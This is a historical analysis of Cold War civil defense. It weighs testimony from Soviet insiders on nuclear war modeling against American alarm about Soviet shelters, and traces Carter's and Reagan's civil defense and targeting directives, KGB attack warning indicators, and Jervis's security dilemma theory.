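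Mozzhorin replied that his institute had modeled both a Soviet first strike and a launch while American missiles were still in the air. "The war cannot be won," he said, and he asked to present the details. Grechko pointed at his watch, and the council rejected the stronger silos.

Hines writes that Mozzhorin presented the results of his modeling, but in Mozzhorin's own account he had time only for the conclusion. Mozzhorin also had a stake in the argument, since he wanted the ministry to pay for better silos. His account was recorded in 1993 by a Moscow institute that his former deputy headed, not by Hines. Still, if the story is broadly right, the missile industry's chief analyst had told the defense minister that the Soviet Union could not win, whichever side fired first.

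Grechko's reaction gives some support to the American alarm, because Gouré later quoted him on the home front. But his view did not prevail. In July 1969 the Defense Council, the country's highest body for military policy, met in Yalta and decided to build missiles that could survive an attack. Mozzhorin said that it also adopted deterrence as official doctrine, with Brezhnev's support. Grechko signed the decision and then delayed the work for years.

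### The exercise of 1972

Three years later, the General Staff showed Brezhnev, Prime Minister Kosygin, Grechko and several other members of the government what an American attack would do. According to Danilevich, who attended, this was the last of three such exercises. It assumed that the United States struck first with 70 percent of its strategic weapons. The General Staff projected that 80 million Soviet citizens would die, the country would lose 85 percent of its industry, and the armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach 3,000 roentgens, several times a fatal dose for anyone in the open.

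The exercise included three real launches of missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. Danilevich remembered him as pale, with a trembling hand, asking Grechko several times for reassurance: "Andrei Antonovich, are you sure this is just an exercise?" Hines and colleagues had noted a similar remark from Danilevich in 1990, that Brezhnev would physically tremble when an exercise required a decision on nuclear weapons. The two accounts are consistent, but Danilevich is the only witness.

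The predicted losses exceed both of McNamara's thresholds for unacceptable damage, but McNamara was describing American retaliation after a Soviet attack, while the General Staff had modeled an American first strike. Danilevich did not say whether the model assumed that anyone had left the cities, and a surprise attack would have left little time to evacuate. Brezhnev therefore probably saw a war in which civil defense helps least. The Americans were worried about the opposite case, in which Moscow chose when the war began and evacuated its cities first.

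The General Staff's estimate of deaths among people who stayed in the cities was close to that of T. K. Jones, who had put the toll at 50 to 105 million. Much would again have depended on digging. If a trench cut the radiation dose to one two-hundredth, as Jones assumed, 3,000 roentgens would become 15, too little to make people ill. The exercise is good evidence that Brezhnev dreaded nuclear war, but it doesn't show what he would have expected after a week of preparation.

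### What became of the studies

Danilevich had written the summary of the 1972 study, but his superiors never circulated it because they thought it would damage morale. Later modelers assumed that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode, and that fewer would burst on the ground and spread fallout. Danilevich said that until the early to mid-1980s, these assumptions made nuclear war look more bearable and a willingness to fight it somewhat more possible.

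Tsygichko described a similar case from 1973. His institute had calculated that Soviet nuclear strikes on NATO's airfields would contaminate Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, since the prevailing winds blow east. The General Staff spent six months checking the model and confirmed the result. Marshal Kulikov, then its chief, told Tsygichko to change the conclusions or retire. Tsygichko refused and kept his job, but his superiors classified the findings so highly that commanders in the field never saw them. Maps for military exercises still showed contamination as neat balloon shapes that troops could drive around.

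Tsygichko thought the generals understood that he was right. But Marxist-Leninist theory required that the Soviet Union be able to win even a nuclear war, and officers who admitted otherwise would have risked military budgets and thousands of their own posts. If his explanation is correct, it helps explain why the civil defense manuals were so optimistic, because their writers could hardly contradict a doctrine that the chief of the General Staff would not let his own modelers question.

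The suppression also makes it hard to generalize about what "the Soviets" believed. The modelers knew how bad a war would be, but many field commanders did not. Danilevich said that the political leaders understood the consequences, but Tsygichko said that Dmitrii Ustinov, who was defense minister from 1976 to 1984 and so during most of the American alarm, never really grasped them.

### The evidence on the other side

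Danilevich also gave testimony that supports the alarm. He told Hines that the General Staff had accepted until the beginning of the 1980s that the Soviet Union could survive a nuclear war. He said it had even expected to win one by hitting the United States and then relying on an overall advantage in weapons. By his account, the General Staff changed its mind as the arsenals grew, because even a tenth of the enemy's weapons would be enough to destroy a state.

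Hines's chapter on the outcome of a nuclear war reports the belief in survival but omits the belief in winning. This omission is serious because Danilevich was his best source and was describing the years of the American alarm. On this point, Team B's claim about Soviet thinking was closer to the General Staff's view than Hines's summary suggests. However, Danilevich attributed the General Staff's confidence to its advantages in missiles, control systems, protected silos and numbers of weapons, and didn't mention shelters or evacuation.

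In written comments on his interviews, Tsygichko recalled that the Soviet Union had stockpiled food and built shelters and other facilities in the hope that life could begin again after a nuclear exchange. The high command spent enormous sums on survival even though scientists had warned that fallout would destroy whatever was left. He concluded that the political leadership was prepared, under certain circumstances, to enter a nuclear war.

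Hines drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same preparations. He thought the network of hardened shelters showed the pessimism of Soviet leaders, who doubted that they could destroy American missiles in time and expected to have to sit through an attack. He also thought the shelters reflected Politburo members' vain hope of preserving their own lives and power.

Neither man had heard a Soviet leader explain why he paid for the shelters. Tsygichko inferred what Soviet leaders believed from what they spent, as most of the American intelligence agencies did in 1986, and being Soviet does not make his inference stronger. Hines's reading seems better to me only for the leaders' bunkers, which a government would build if it expected to be hit. But a government planning to strike first would also expect some retaliation, so the bunkers aren't conclusive evidence.

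The witnesses were clearer about vulnerability. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union never regarded its own vulnerability as desirable, and Tsygichko said that its strategists never considered accepting mutual assured destruction. Hines agreed and thought that Garthoff, who had relied on published texts and conversations with Soviet diplomats, had overstated Soviet acceptance of the idea. Soviet leaders who wanted to reduce their country's vulnerability could have built a large civil defense program without planning to start a war.

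### Why American analysts went wrong

According to Hines, most American officials and specialists correctly believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid nuclear war and would fight if deterrence failed. Some erred on the reassuring side by assuming that Moscow was content with parity. He blamed the more alarmist mistakes on a small group that was especially influential from about 1975 to 1985.

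Nobody in Washington could have known about Brezhnev's trembling hand, but Hines believed that analysts already had enough evidence to be uncertain. He faulted them for assuming that the Soviet leadership held a single view and so treating any sign of disagreement as deception. In fact, Ustinov and Grechko had fought for years over whether missiles should be able to survive an attack. Hines also found that some analysts quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they still described policy in the early 1980s. In his view, analysts also wrongly compared what Soviet generals wrote about fighting a war with what American political scientists wrote about preventing one.

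Translation added to the misunderstanding. Some Americans translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting". Soviet translators used *ustrashenie*, which means frightening someone, for American "deterrence", and a milder word for Soviet policy. American speeches meant to reassure Moscow could therefore sound like threats.

Hines mainly argued that analysts who wanted Washington to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war found it awkward to say so openly, and safer to describe a Soviet Union that was already preparing for one. One senior strategist admitted to him that he and others had used this picture to embarrass Americans who relied on deterrence alone. Hines thought the people who accused others of mirror-imaging were the worst offenders, because they attributed to Moscow the strategy they wanted for Washington.

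This explanation fits the dispute over civil defense fairly well. Nitze wanted American shelters, and Huntington used estimates of Soviet survival to argue for a larger American program. But Hines had opposed these analysts inside the government, and his case rests largely on his own experience and one unnamed strategist. People can also want a bigger program because they sincerely believe the other side has one.

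He also argued that Americans had overlooked the power of the Soviet arms industry, which kept producing missiles the military had not asked for and so made the buildup look planned. Marshall, who had funded the research, was not fully persuaded, according to the National Security Archive. Even if the argument is true of missiles, it does not explain the shelters, which were a different organization's responsibility.

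American analysts mistook Soviet protection for a sign of aggressive intent, and Soviet analysts made the same mistake about the lack of protection at American missile silos. Tsygichko recalled that satellite photographs showed the silos with little overhead protection, close together and near their control centers. The General Staff reasoned that the Americans could not intend such missiles to survive an attack and must therefore mean to fire them first.

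The Soviets also assumed the worst about American industry. Sergei Blagovolin, a Moscow economist, told Hines and colleagues about an estimate from around 1971 that he had worked on as a young man. According to the estimate, within months of mobilizing, the United States could be building 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. Officials used the estimate to justify Soviet arms programs for the next two decades.

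### Geist's history, and Chernobyl

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had the archival material that Hines had been unable to get. His *Armageddon Insurance* (2019) is a history of civil defense in the United States and the Soviet Union based on American, Russian and Ukrainian documents. Geist argues that both countries' nuclear policies came out of power struggles between institutions pursuing their own narrow interests, rather than from rational strategy or technical judgment. He also argues that each country's civil defense reflected its own cultural preoccupations and blind spots.

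If Geist is right, the growth of the Soviet program reflected who was winning budget arguments more than what the Politburo expected in a war. Marshal Chuikov's lobbying in 1965 and the factory managers' reluctance to spend money on civil defense are both consistent with this explanation. Such competition could produce a large staff and many plans but few shelters for ordinary people. But an organization that grows for selfish reasons can still persuade a country's leaders that it works. Geist's argument therefore makes the program's size weaker evidence that Soviet leaders believed in civil defense, but it doesn't rule out that they did.

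The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 tested part of the civil defense system. The authorities did not begin to evacuate Pripyat, the plant workers' town of nearly 50,000 people, until the afternoon of the following day. Buses then emptied the town within a few hours, so the long delay came before the order to leave. Evacuation plans for a nuclear war depended on officials giving that order in time to hundreds of cities at once.

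Chernobyl was an easier test than a war in most respects. The rest of the country was intact and could send buses, soldiers and doctors, and nobody was attacking the roads. But a government that feared an American attack might have acted faster than one still trying to find out what had happened to a reactor. The accident is therefore better evidence of how slowly officials could react to a surprise than of how they would have handled an evacuation planned days ahead.

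Danilevich told Hines that, until Chernobyl, the General Staff had not considered what would happen if a war destroyed nuclear and chemical plants. The forecast of 80 million dead that so frightened Brezhnev in 1972 had apparently left out the effects of such destruction.

### The four steps in retrospect

Later evidence supports the claim that the program was large. Tsygichko remembered heavy spending on shelters and stockpiles, which is consistent with the CIA's earlier findings on bunkers for Soviet leaders. The program was largest in staff, plans and protection for officials, and much smaller in shelter for ordinary people.

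Whether Soviet civil defense would have worked is still partly unknown. For a surprise attack, the General Staff's own figures come close to refuting Jones's claim that the country would recover in two to four years, because they put the loss of industry at 85 percent. None of Hines's witnesses described a Soviet estimate for an attack after the cities had been evacuated, which was the case Jones and the arms control agency disagreed about. Chernobyl gives some reason to doubt that an evacuation would have started on time.

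The evidence gives less support to the claim that Soviet leaders believed in the program, though it does not quite refute it. Until about 1980 the General Staff thought the country could survive a nuclear war, and Danilevich testified that it hoped to win, which counts against the view that the alarm was baseless. But he attributed that hope to weapons. No witness recalled Brezhnev, Grechko or Ustinov expressing confidence in shelters or evacuation, and Danilevich remembered that the casualty figures had terrified both Brezhnev and Kosygin. Better evidence would have to come from Politburo or Defense Council papers on civil defense.

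The testimony most undermines the last step, the claim that confidence in civil defense made Soviet leaders readier for war. Soviet officers did plan to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, but they said this was because they feared their forces would not survive it. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the missile forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles. The missile forces' institute estimated 10 percent. Viktor Surikov, Mozzhorin's former deputy, said that knowledgeable leaders favored preemption because they did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond.

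In these accounts, poor protection made Soviet officers more inclined to fire early, whereas in the four-step argument better protection makes a government bolder. Stronger silos and command posts could therefore have made a crisis safer by giving officers less reason to fire early. This reasoning is about missiles and headquarters, so it doesn't show that sheltering civilians would have had the same effect.

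## How Washington and Moscow acted on their fears

A government that fears a rival's civil defense can try to limit it by treaty, build more of its own, or aim more weapons at what the rival is protecting. The Carter administration considered all three between 1977 and 1980. It made no progress on a treaty, spent little on its own program, and changed its nuclear targeting mainly because of Soviet missiles. Moscow mocked American shelters in public, but by the early 1980s Soviet intelligence was watching Western shelters for signs that the West was preparing to attack.

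### Carter's proposal to limit civil defense

In *Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev* (1977), written on March 4, six weeks after he took office, Carter listed ten matters on which he thought the two governments already agreed or soon could. The eighth was "a limitation on civil defense measures." He hoped that settling these relatively uncontroversial questions would create momentum for the harder ones. The next day, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Brzezinski that some of the topics had no direct connection with the strategic arms agreement Moscow wanted to finish. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko made a similar complaint to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance in Moscow. Both men objected to the crowded agenda, and neither singled out civil defense.

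On March 30, 1977, Carter told reporters that Moscow had not accepted his main proposals on missiles but had agreed to set up eight study groups. One would look for a way to "mutually agree on forgoing major efforts in civil defense" (Carter, *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, 1977). Four days later, he described the problem as "excessive expenditures on civil defense" (Carter and Vance, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*, 1977). Within a month, he had proposed limiting civil defense measures, major efforts and spending, each of which would have required quite a different treaty.

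Officials from seven agencies then tried to work out what the United States wanted from the talks. They finished a paper on June 23, and David Aaron (1977) circulated it to the agency heads in *US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group*. The officials wrote that the Moscow meetings had included no substantive discussion of civil defense. The Soviets had agreed only to consider a working group, which was less than Carter had announced, and were waiting for Washington to propose an agenda, which it didn't have. The officials attributed the initiative to worry about how an unconstrained Soviet buildup would affect perceptions of the strategic balance, but they called American objectives in the talks "as yet undefined."

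The two governments used different terms. Soviet "civil defense" included protecting leaders, keeping important factories running, sheltering and evacuating the population, and planning for recovery. Americans called the comparable work "civil emergency preparedness," which the public associated partly with natural disasters. The officials thought any negotiation would have to begin by defining these terms.

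In August 1978 Brzezinski told colleagues that Moscow probably would not respond if the United States proposed talks on civil defense then. Washington never persuaded the Soviets to negotiate limits. For at least the first three months, however, the Soviets were waiting to hear what the Americans had in mind, so their lack of enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much they valued their shelters.

### What a treaty would have had to count

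The ABM Treaty limited things that each side could count, such as interceptor launchers, but civil defense offered few of these. If the two governments had capped spending at $1 billion a year, the Soviet program, which cost about $2 billion at American prices, would have had to shrink by half. But Moscow was paying only about 400 million rubles for the items in that estimate and would surely have disputed the conversion. Washington was spending about $140 million a year, according to the National Security Council, so it could have expanded its program sevenfold.

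A limit on civil defense activities would have conflicted with disaster relief, which needs many of the same preparations. Blanchard's *American Civil Defense 1945* (1985), a history by a federal civil defense planner, lists warning, communications, medical care, moving people, shelter, food and water among the functions common to tornadoes, chemical accidents and nuclear attack. Restricting preparations to move and feed large numbers of people would have left both countries less ready for floods, and an exemption for disaster relief would have covered most of what a wartime evacuation needs.

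Blast shelters would have been easier to define, because few peacetime disasters require a bunker that can withstand 50 psi. But inspectors would have had to find them, and American analysts were still discovering Soviet bunkers in the 1980s. A shelter ban would also not have covered evacuation, and most of the lives that American analysts expected the Soviet program to save depended on it.

### Three views of civil defense and deterrence

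PRM-32, the Carter administration's review of civil defense, dealt with policy as well as casualties. The National Security Council set its terms in *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–32*, asking how strategically useful each country's civil defense was and what the United States should do about it. Members of the working group, which Huntington chaired, disagreed about whether civil defense affected deterrence at all, a question their models could not settle. Huntington attached a summary of the rival views and the assumptions behind them to *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*.

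Some analysts thought civil defense was part of the strategic balance. They assumed that an opponent weighing the likely losses and risks of war would consider how many people each side could protect, and that a country with more survivors would recover better. They also assumed that deterrence requires a willingness to act, and that leaders who cannot protect their own people will hesitate. If so, a Soviet advantage in civil defense would undermine American confidence in a crisis and encourage Moscow to take risks. Nitze made essentially this argument in 1976.

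Other analysts thought civil defense made no difference to deterrence. They argued that offensive weapons were so destructive, especially with missile defenses banned, that the lives saved would hardly affect anyone's decisions. They saw no demonstrated link between the number of survivors and a nation's recovery. They also argued that civil defense had not influenced American leaders' decisions in past crises.

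Some also feared that civil defense made war more likely by giving policymakers the illusion that they could limit the damage. This view depended on leaders greatly overestimating what civil defense could do. Its supporters added that, in extreme cases, unrealistic claims about civil defense could harm stability more than an actual program would.

Analysts who feared Soviet coercion and analysts who feared an illusion of safety both believed that perceptions mattered, but they drew opposite conclusions about an American civil defense program. The people who denied any effect had the most direct evidence, which came from past crises. But that evidence concerned American leaders, who had never had much civil defense to rely on, so it was a poor guide to how Soviet leaders would behave with a large program.

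### Four possible policies

The working group turned these disagreements into four policies for the United States. Huntington predicted which agencies would support each.

| Policy | Reasoning | Expected supporters |
|---|---|---|
| "Myth of civil defense" | Protection would be ineffective, and claims that it works could weaken deterrence | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| Insurance | The government has a duty to save lives if deterrence fails, whatever the Soviets do | State Department, Office of Management and Budget |
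| Equivalent survivability | Similar proportions of each country's leaders, population and economy should survive | Joint Chiefs of Staff, the civil defense agencies, National Security Council staff, probably the CIA |
| Equivalent programs | The United States should match the Soviet effort itself, because nobody can be sure how others will judge its other advantages | None |

People who called civil defense a myth could still promise to watch the Soviet program closely and, if it improved, change American forces or targets to cancel the improvement. Moscow would then have gained little safety from its shelters and might have faced more warheads, as usually happens in a security dilemma.

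Huntington favored equivalent survivability, an idea that came from the National Security Council staff. He expected the arms control agency to say the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead, and he answered that this was for the survivors to decide. He argued that the existing evacuation plans were nearly useless because they needed about a year of preparation in a crisis, and he doubted the Soviets would give that much warning before another Berlin blockade. A larger program would reduce the preparation time to one or two weeks.

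The options varied widely in cost. According to the National Security Council, continuing at the current level would cost $700 million over five years, and the better evacuation program would cost about $1.6 billion. Building blast shelters across the areas at risk within five years would cost $65 billion. Huntington dismissed this shelter plan as politically impossible, along with a slower one to put shelters into new buildings.

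### A meeting in August 1978

The Policy Review Committee (1978), a group of senior officials chaired that day by Defense Secretary Harold Brown, met on August 3 to choose a policy. Brown said he did not worry about Soviet civil defense being effective, but he thought an option to evacuate American cities was worth $100 million. He also said he was uncomfortable putting "equivalent survivability" in writing. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned that if the administration announced that civil defense was part of the strategic balance and Congress then refused to pay for it, the public and the allies would be needlessly frightened.

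Brzezinski was more worried about a crisis. He imagined the Soviets evacuating their cities in an orderly way while Americans fled theirs in disorder, which would weaken the president's position in negotiations. In 1977 Carter had wanted both countries to avoid spending heavily on civil defense, but his adviser now also wanted an American program as a bargaining chip. Brzezinski thought that if the United States improved its civil defense, Moscow would probably agree to talks within a year or two, and that civil defense could play the part in a future arms treaty that missile defense had played in 1972.

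Brzezinski then proposed a test of Soviet intentions. If Moscow refused to cut back its civil defense, he said, that would be "a sure sign of their seriousness about their war fighting doctrine." Brown rightly rejected this. A government might refuse for the peaceful reasons Garthoff had suggested, or because it saw no way to verify the cuts. American officials were about to recommend a larger civil defense program themselves, and none of them regarded that as proof that the United States meant to fight a nuclear war.

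### Directive 41 and the money behind it

The committee's staff looked for a compromise. In a draft later that month, the National Security Council replaced "equivalent" with "enhanced" survivability and called for modest improvements that would contribute "in part" to the strategic balance. Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 in September, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted from the declassified directive in 1980. Under the directive, civil defense was supposed to strengthen deterrence, make the United States harder to coerce, and help maintain the perception that the strategic balance favored the United States.

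The main method was crisis relocation, moving people out of likely target areas during a crisis that might lead to war. The program was older than the directive. Blanchard traces it to 1975, when Schlesinger gave two reasons for it. He wanted Washington to be able to respond in kind if Moscow tried to intimidate it by emptying Soviet cities, and he expected evacuation to reduce deaths if an attack seemed imminent. The first reason shows that Soviet civil defense directly affected American policy.

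Outsiders drew conclusions about American intentions from the new plans. In December 1978, NZPA-Reuter's *Carter group 'may revise nuclear stance'* relayed a *New York Times* report that Washington was quietly improving its capacity to fight a limited nuclear war. The newspaper saw the renewed interest in evacuating cities as the strongest sign of the change, much as American analysts had inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet evacuation plans.

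But the money did not follow. Blanchard's figures, with one from Air & Space Forces Magazine for 1981, show how little changed.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | What Congress provided | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | $76 million | $87 million | Down 6% |
| 1980 | Almost no real growth | The lowest amount on record after inflation | Down |
| 1981 | A modest increase | A modest increase | Up about 12% |
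| 1983 | $252 million | $147.8 million | Up about 6% |
| 1984 | $253 million | $169 million | Up about 9% |

The administration's first budget prepared after Directive 41, for 1980, led to the lowest appropriation in the program's history, adjusted for inflation. The increase for 1981 went mainly to communities near missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that about 40 million people lived in these areas, and that Soviet spending per person was still about 16 times the American level.

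Officials who thought the Soviet program dangerous might still have spent little on civil defense, either because they preferred to answer it with missiles or because they thought Americans would never pay for shelters. But if they had believed that a Soviet evacuation could force an American president to surrender, they would have had good reason to ask for more money than they did.

The creation of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 is also poor evidence of alarm. According to Atomic Archive, Congress had agreed the year before to combine civil defense with the offices that handled peacetime disasters. States and cities had wanted a single agency, partly because the budget office had tried to restrict civil defense money to preparations for attack. Huntington had warned that without a clear policy, the new agency would follow its "natural tendencies" and put natural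 disasters first.

### Reagan's plan and "enough shovels"

Reagan asked for more money, but his policy was close to Carter's. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 26* (1982) repeated much of Directive 41 and added a deadline. By the end of 1989, the government was to have plans and equipment that would let about 80 percent of Americans survive an attack, provided they had warning and had left the cities. The directive also called for studies of industrial protection and of blast shelters for four million key workers. An earlier version, *NSDD 23*, had set a 1987 target for the shelters.

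Reagan's directive made the population's survival "even in a protracted general war" a national priority. A Soviet analyst who followed Team B's rule of taking authoritative internal statements at face value could have concluded that Washington expected to fight a long nuclear war and survive it. But the directive also described civil defense as a complement to offensive forces, which remained the main means of deterrence.

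T. K. Jones, by then a deputy under secretary of defense, harmed the program more than any Soviet commentator did. He told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that people could dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of dirt on top. *Time* quoted his conclusion, "Everyone's going to make it if there are enough shovels to go around." According to his Truthdig obituary, *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided 'Enough Shovels' Remark*, he also said that without protection half the population would die and recovery would take a couple of generations, but that with "the Russian methods" recovery might take two to four years.

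Jones had given Congress the same recovery time for Soviet industry in 1976. The Oak Ridge trials had shown that the advice about digging was not absurd, but Jones's own calculations did not show that "everyone" would survive. Even in his most favorable Soviet case, about 2 percent of the population died, which would have been more than four million people in the United States.

A Senate subcommittee summoned Jones to explain himself, but the Pentagon at first sent Assistant Secretary Richard Perle instead. Jones appeared with Perle on March 31, 1982. Blanchard records that opponents of the program said it would "make nuclear war plans credible to the Soviets and acceptable to Americans." They inferred aggressive intent from their own government's civil defense, just as alarmed Americans had from Moscow's.

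Congress gave Reagan well under two-thirds of the civil defense money he requested for 1983. The House Appropriations Committee still wanted better civil defense but did not believe crisis relocation would work. FEMA then presented its plans as preparation for every kind of emergency, from hurricanes to nuclear war. The chairmen of two House subcommittees thought FEMA had changed little except the wording. The Senate Armed Services Committee had the opposite concern and warned FEMA not to divert money from preparing for nuclear attack.

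State and local governments also had considerable power over the program. At the 1978 meeting, Bardyl Tirana, who ran the Pentagon's civil defense agency, said that all but $40 million of his budget supported state and local organizations. He said they would withdraw if Washington redirected that money to evacuation planning, and that replacing them would cost at least twice as much. Many local directors cared more about floods and storms than about nuclear war. In the early 1980s some communities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part in crisis relocation planning.

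By the mid-1980s, Reagan's own budget office was proposing to cut FEMA's civil defense budget from $181 million to $119 million. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* opposed the cut, which would apparently end the relocation program. In 1987, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 259* committed civil defense to supporting state and local preparation for all hazards, as long as this also helped the country prepare for an attack.

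### Directive 59 and the Soviet missiles

The Carter administration made a larger change to its nuclear war plans. Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 on July 25, 1980, to give presidents more flexibility in planning and fighting a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The previous directive, from 1974, had emphasized the cities and industry that the Soviet Union would need for its recovery after a war. The new one kept those targets in the main war plan but otherwise gave priority to military forces, war-supporting industry, and the command and communications network. That network included the bunkers from which Soviet leaders would direct a war, so the best-protected part of the Soviet civil defense program became a more important target.

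Soviet civil defense does not appear to have caused this change. The best evidence is a memorandum to Carter, *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, in which Brzezinski (1980) explained the reasons for the new strategy. He listed Directives 41 and 59 as parts of one series and wrote that Soviet force development had driven the whole revision. Moscow had kept building after reaching rough equality, and its missiles had become larger and more accurate. He described civil defense as part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part."

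The order of events also suggests that the missiles were the main cause of Directive 59. Schlesinger had argued for limited strikes on military targets in 1974, before the alarm over civil defense reached Congress. American planners would have wanted to hit Soviet headquarters even without Soviet civil defense. Civil defense probably had some influence on them, because studies showing tens of millions more Soviet survivors made a threat against the population less convincing. But without the new missiles, those studies probably would not have led to the directive.

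Directive 58, a companion directive from June 1980, called for a new way to keep the presidency functioning under repeated nuclear attack. Brzezinski explained that under the existing system, the United States might not be able to survive a well-planned attack on its command network and retaliate in a coordinated way. He considered the American preparations necessary for deterrence, although Team B had treated similar Soviet preparations as evidence that Moscow rejected it.

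### What Moscow made of American shelters

Soviet commentators generally described American civil defense as useless. In a 1964 book edited by Grechko, Colonel General O. Tolstikov wrote that the Cuban missile crisis had shown its "complete inability" to do its job. He thought Americans' fear of nuclear war made it hard to recruit staff, and he blamed the people who had stirred up that fear. In November 1978, when Carter's civil defense plans became public, Radio Moscow told English-speaking listeners that friendship with the Soviet Union, not bomb shelters, would protect Americans. Two weeks earlier it had told Chinese listeners that their tunnels could not protect them from nuclear bombs or even heavy conventional ones.

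Soviet citizens read something different in May of the same year, when a Soviet civil defense magazine complained that some people still thought death was inevitable in the area of a nuclear strike. The magazine insisted that there was a defense against every weapon. At least one of these messages was propaganda, and perhaps both were. The broadcasts and the magazine are therefore poor evidence that Soviet officials privately dismissed American shelters or trusted their own.

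Soviet writers who accused the United States of preparing for nuclear war usually had stronger evidence to cite than shelters. A 1970 Soviet textbook, printed in 500,000 copies, cited American alliances, the Vietnam War and the arms race in its introduction but did not mention American civil defense. Even Marshal Chuikov, who took American civil defense seriously in 1965, had not presented it as a warning of attack.

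### RYaN and the price of blood

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Its name, RYaN, came from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station instructions listing what to watch. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was secretly working for Britain, copied them. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published the instructions in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

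Civil defense appears near the top of the list. Officers were to locate shelters, as well as basements, garages and tunnels that could be used as shelters, and check their condition from time to time. They were to report at once if anyone began preparing them for the population. They were also to find out how several blood donor centers worked and what they paid. Burn victims need many transfusions, so a sudden increase in the number of centers or the price of blood could mean that a government was expecting mass casualties. Headquarters asked its officers to track this price even in Britain, where donors were not paid.

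The instructions show that Soviet intelligence was prepared to treat medical and protective measures as signs of an attack. But KGB officers were looking mainly for sudden changes in a crisis, such as workers hurriedly clearing out a shelter. They were much less interested in standing programs, so a shelter that had been ready for years would not have met the test. This focus was reasonable because a government about to attack has a particular reason to hurry, but a government that thinks it is about to be attacked also has reason to hurry.

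RYaN is weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Gordievsky said that officers in London doubted the threat but sent alarming reports because headquarters expected them. Historians still disagree about how seriously the leadership took the results. The London list concerned Britain, so it does not show that American relocation plans had frightened Moscow.

The Americans intended to watch for much the same thing. At the 1978 meeting, Admiral Turner said that satellites and other systems would probably detect a Soviet evacuation, which he expected to move two million people an hour for the first two days. Some of his colleagues thought an evacuation at that rate would be too slow to notice, though it would move about 96 million people from their homes in 48 hours. Brown said the United States could bring its forces to high alert in the same period. Both countries had chosen to rely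 on evacuation because it was cheaper than building shelters in peacetime, so both had plans that would look most like preparation for war at the height of a crisis.

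## When protective measures alarm a rival: theory and comparison cases

A shelter can look harmless in one country and threatening in another. Political scientists usually explain the difference with the theory in Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), published while the Carter administration was reviewing its civil defense policy. Jervis wanted to know when a state can make itself safer without making others less safe.

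### Jervis's two variables

The first variable is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when a state can destroy the other side's army and take its territory more easily than it can defend its own. Jervis divided this variable into two questions. One is whether a dollar spent on defense offsets a dollar spent on attacking forces, which mostly affects arms races. The other is whether a government does better to strike first or to wait, which mostly affects crises.

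The second variable is whether other governments can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive measures look alike | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | States threaten each other somewhat, but both can still be fairly safe |
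| Defensive and offensive measures look different | Peaceful states can buy defenses that threaten nobody, but aggression may pay | The safest case: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by doing so |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, because governments expected whoever attacked first to win quickly. They acted on this belief even though trenches and machine guns favored the defender.

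Jervis considered fortifications the clearest example of a defensive measure, since a fort cannot occupy anyone's territory. An aggressor may still want forts, to protect one border while attacking across another or as insurance in case the war goes badly. Jervis cited a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister, reported by Churchill. The minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not help them by invading Germany, and would change their foreign policies. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel similarly depended on antiaircraft missiles to protect its advancing troops.

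In a much older case described by Thucydides, Sparta asked Athens not to rebuild its city walls after the Persian Wars. The Athenian leader Themistocles kept the Spartans talking until the walls were high enough to defend. Sparta had the best army in Greece, and Athens had the best fleet. In the Peloponnesian War decades later, the Athenians stayed behind their walls while Spartan troops burned their fields and Athenian ships raided the coast of the Peloponnese. The Spartans had been right that the walls would make Athens harder to coerce, whether or not Themistocles was already thinking of such a war.

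Nuclear deterrence changes which protective measures Jervis's theory counts as offensive. If each side relies on being able to kill the other's civilians in retaliation, he wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense." A state that could protect its own population could use force to change the status quo. He therefore classified city defenses, including passive ones such as shelters, as predominantly offensive, along with very accurate warheads. He considered stronger missile silos purely defensive because they do not make a first strike easier.

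Jervis saw some evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to regain the ability to defend itself, and warned that this would create a severe security dilemma even if Moscow had no aggressive plans. His position was more careful than Team B's because it separated the effect of Soviet civil defense from its motive. But civil defense is offensive in his sense only if it protects people well enough to matter, and the American casualty models had not settled whether Soviet measures would.

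The same article also contains an argument for resilience. States that can survive a surprise attack, Jervis wrote, "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace." After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent became dangerous. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait, and claimed a right to intervene in its neighbors' affairs. But if one state becomes much safer than all the others, they have little they can threaten to keep it from behaving badly.

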